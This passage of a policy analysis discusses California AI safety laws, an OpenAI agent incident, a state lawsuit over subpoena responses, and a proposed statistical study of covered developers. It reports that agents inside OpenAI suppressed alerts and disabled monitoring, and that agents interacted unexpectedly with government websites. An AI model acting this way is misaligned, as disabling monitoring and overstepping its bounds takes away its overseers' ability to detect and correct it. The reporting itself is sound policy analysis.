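The laws led to documents, while the incident led to tighter isolation, more monitoring and accounts of failures. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. About a year later, within weeks of the attack, it asked for the law to require monitoring during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems. He thinks the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller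 competitors, but that the safeguards may also be necessary.

In the autumn, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press. But California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports. If that is true, OpenAI was more willing to publish its own accounts than to answer subpoenas fully.

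Legal pressure may also explain part of what OpenAI published after the incident. OpenAI knew that attorneys general, European officials and possible plaintiffs would examine its conduct, and a company in an unregulated industry might have published less. The effects of incidents and laws will now be even harder to separate, because incidents are leading to new rules. California's governor has signed two more AI safety bills since the attack, and a bipartisan group of attorneys general has asked Congress to act.

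Researchers could copy the power-plant study and compare developers covered by the laws with those below the revenue threshold. The small number of companies makes them easy to compare by reading but weakens this kind of statistical test. If 5 of 8 covered developers improved their safety testing and only 2 of 6 others did, a gap at least that large in favour of the covered group would arise by chance about 30% of the time.
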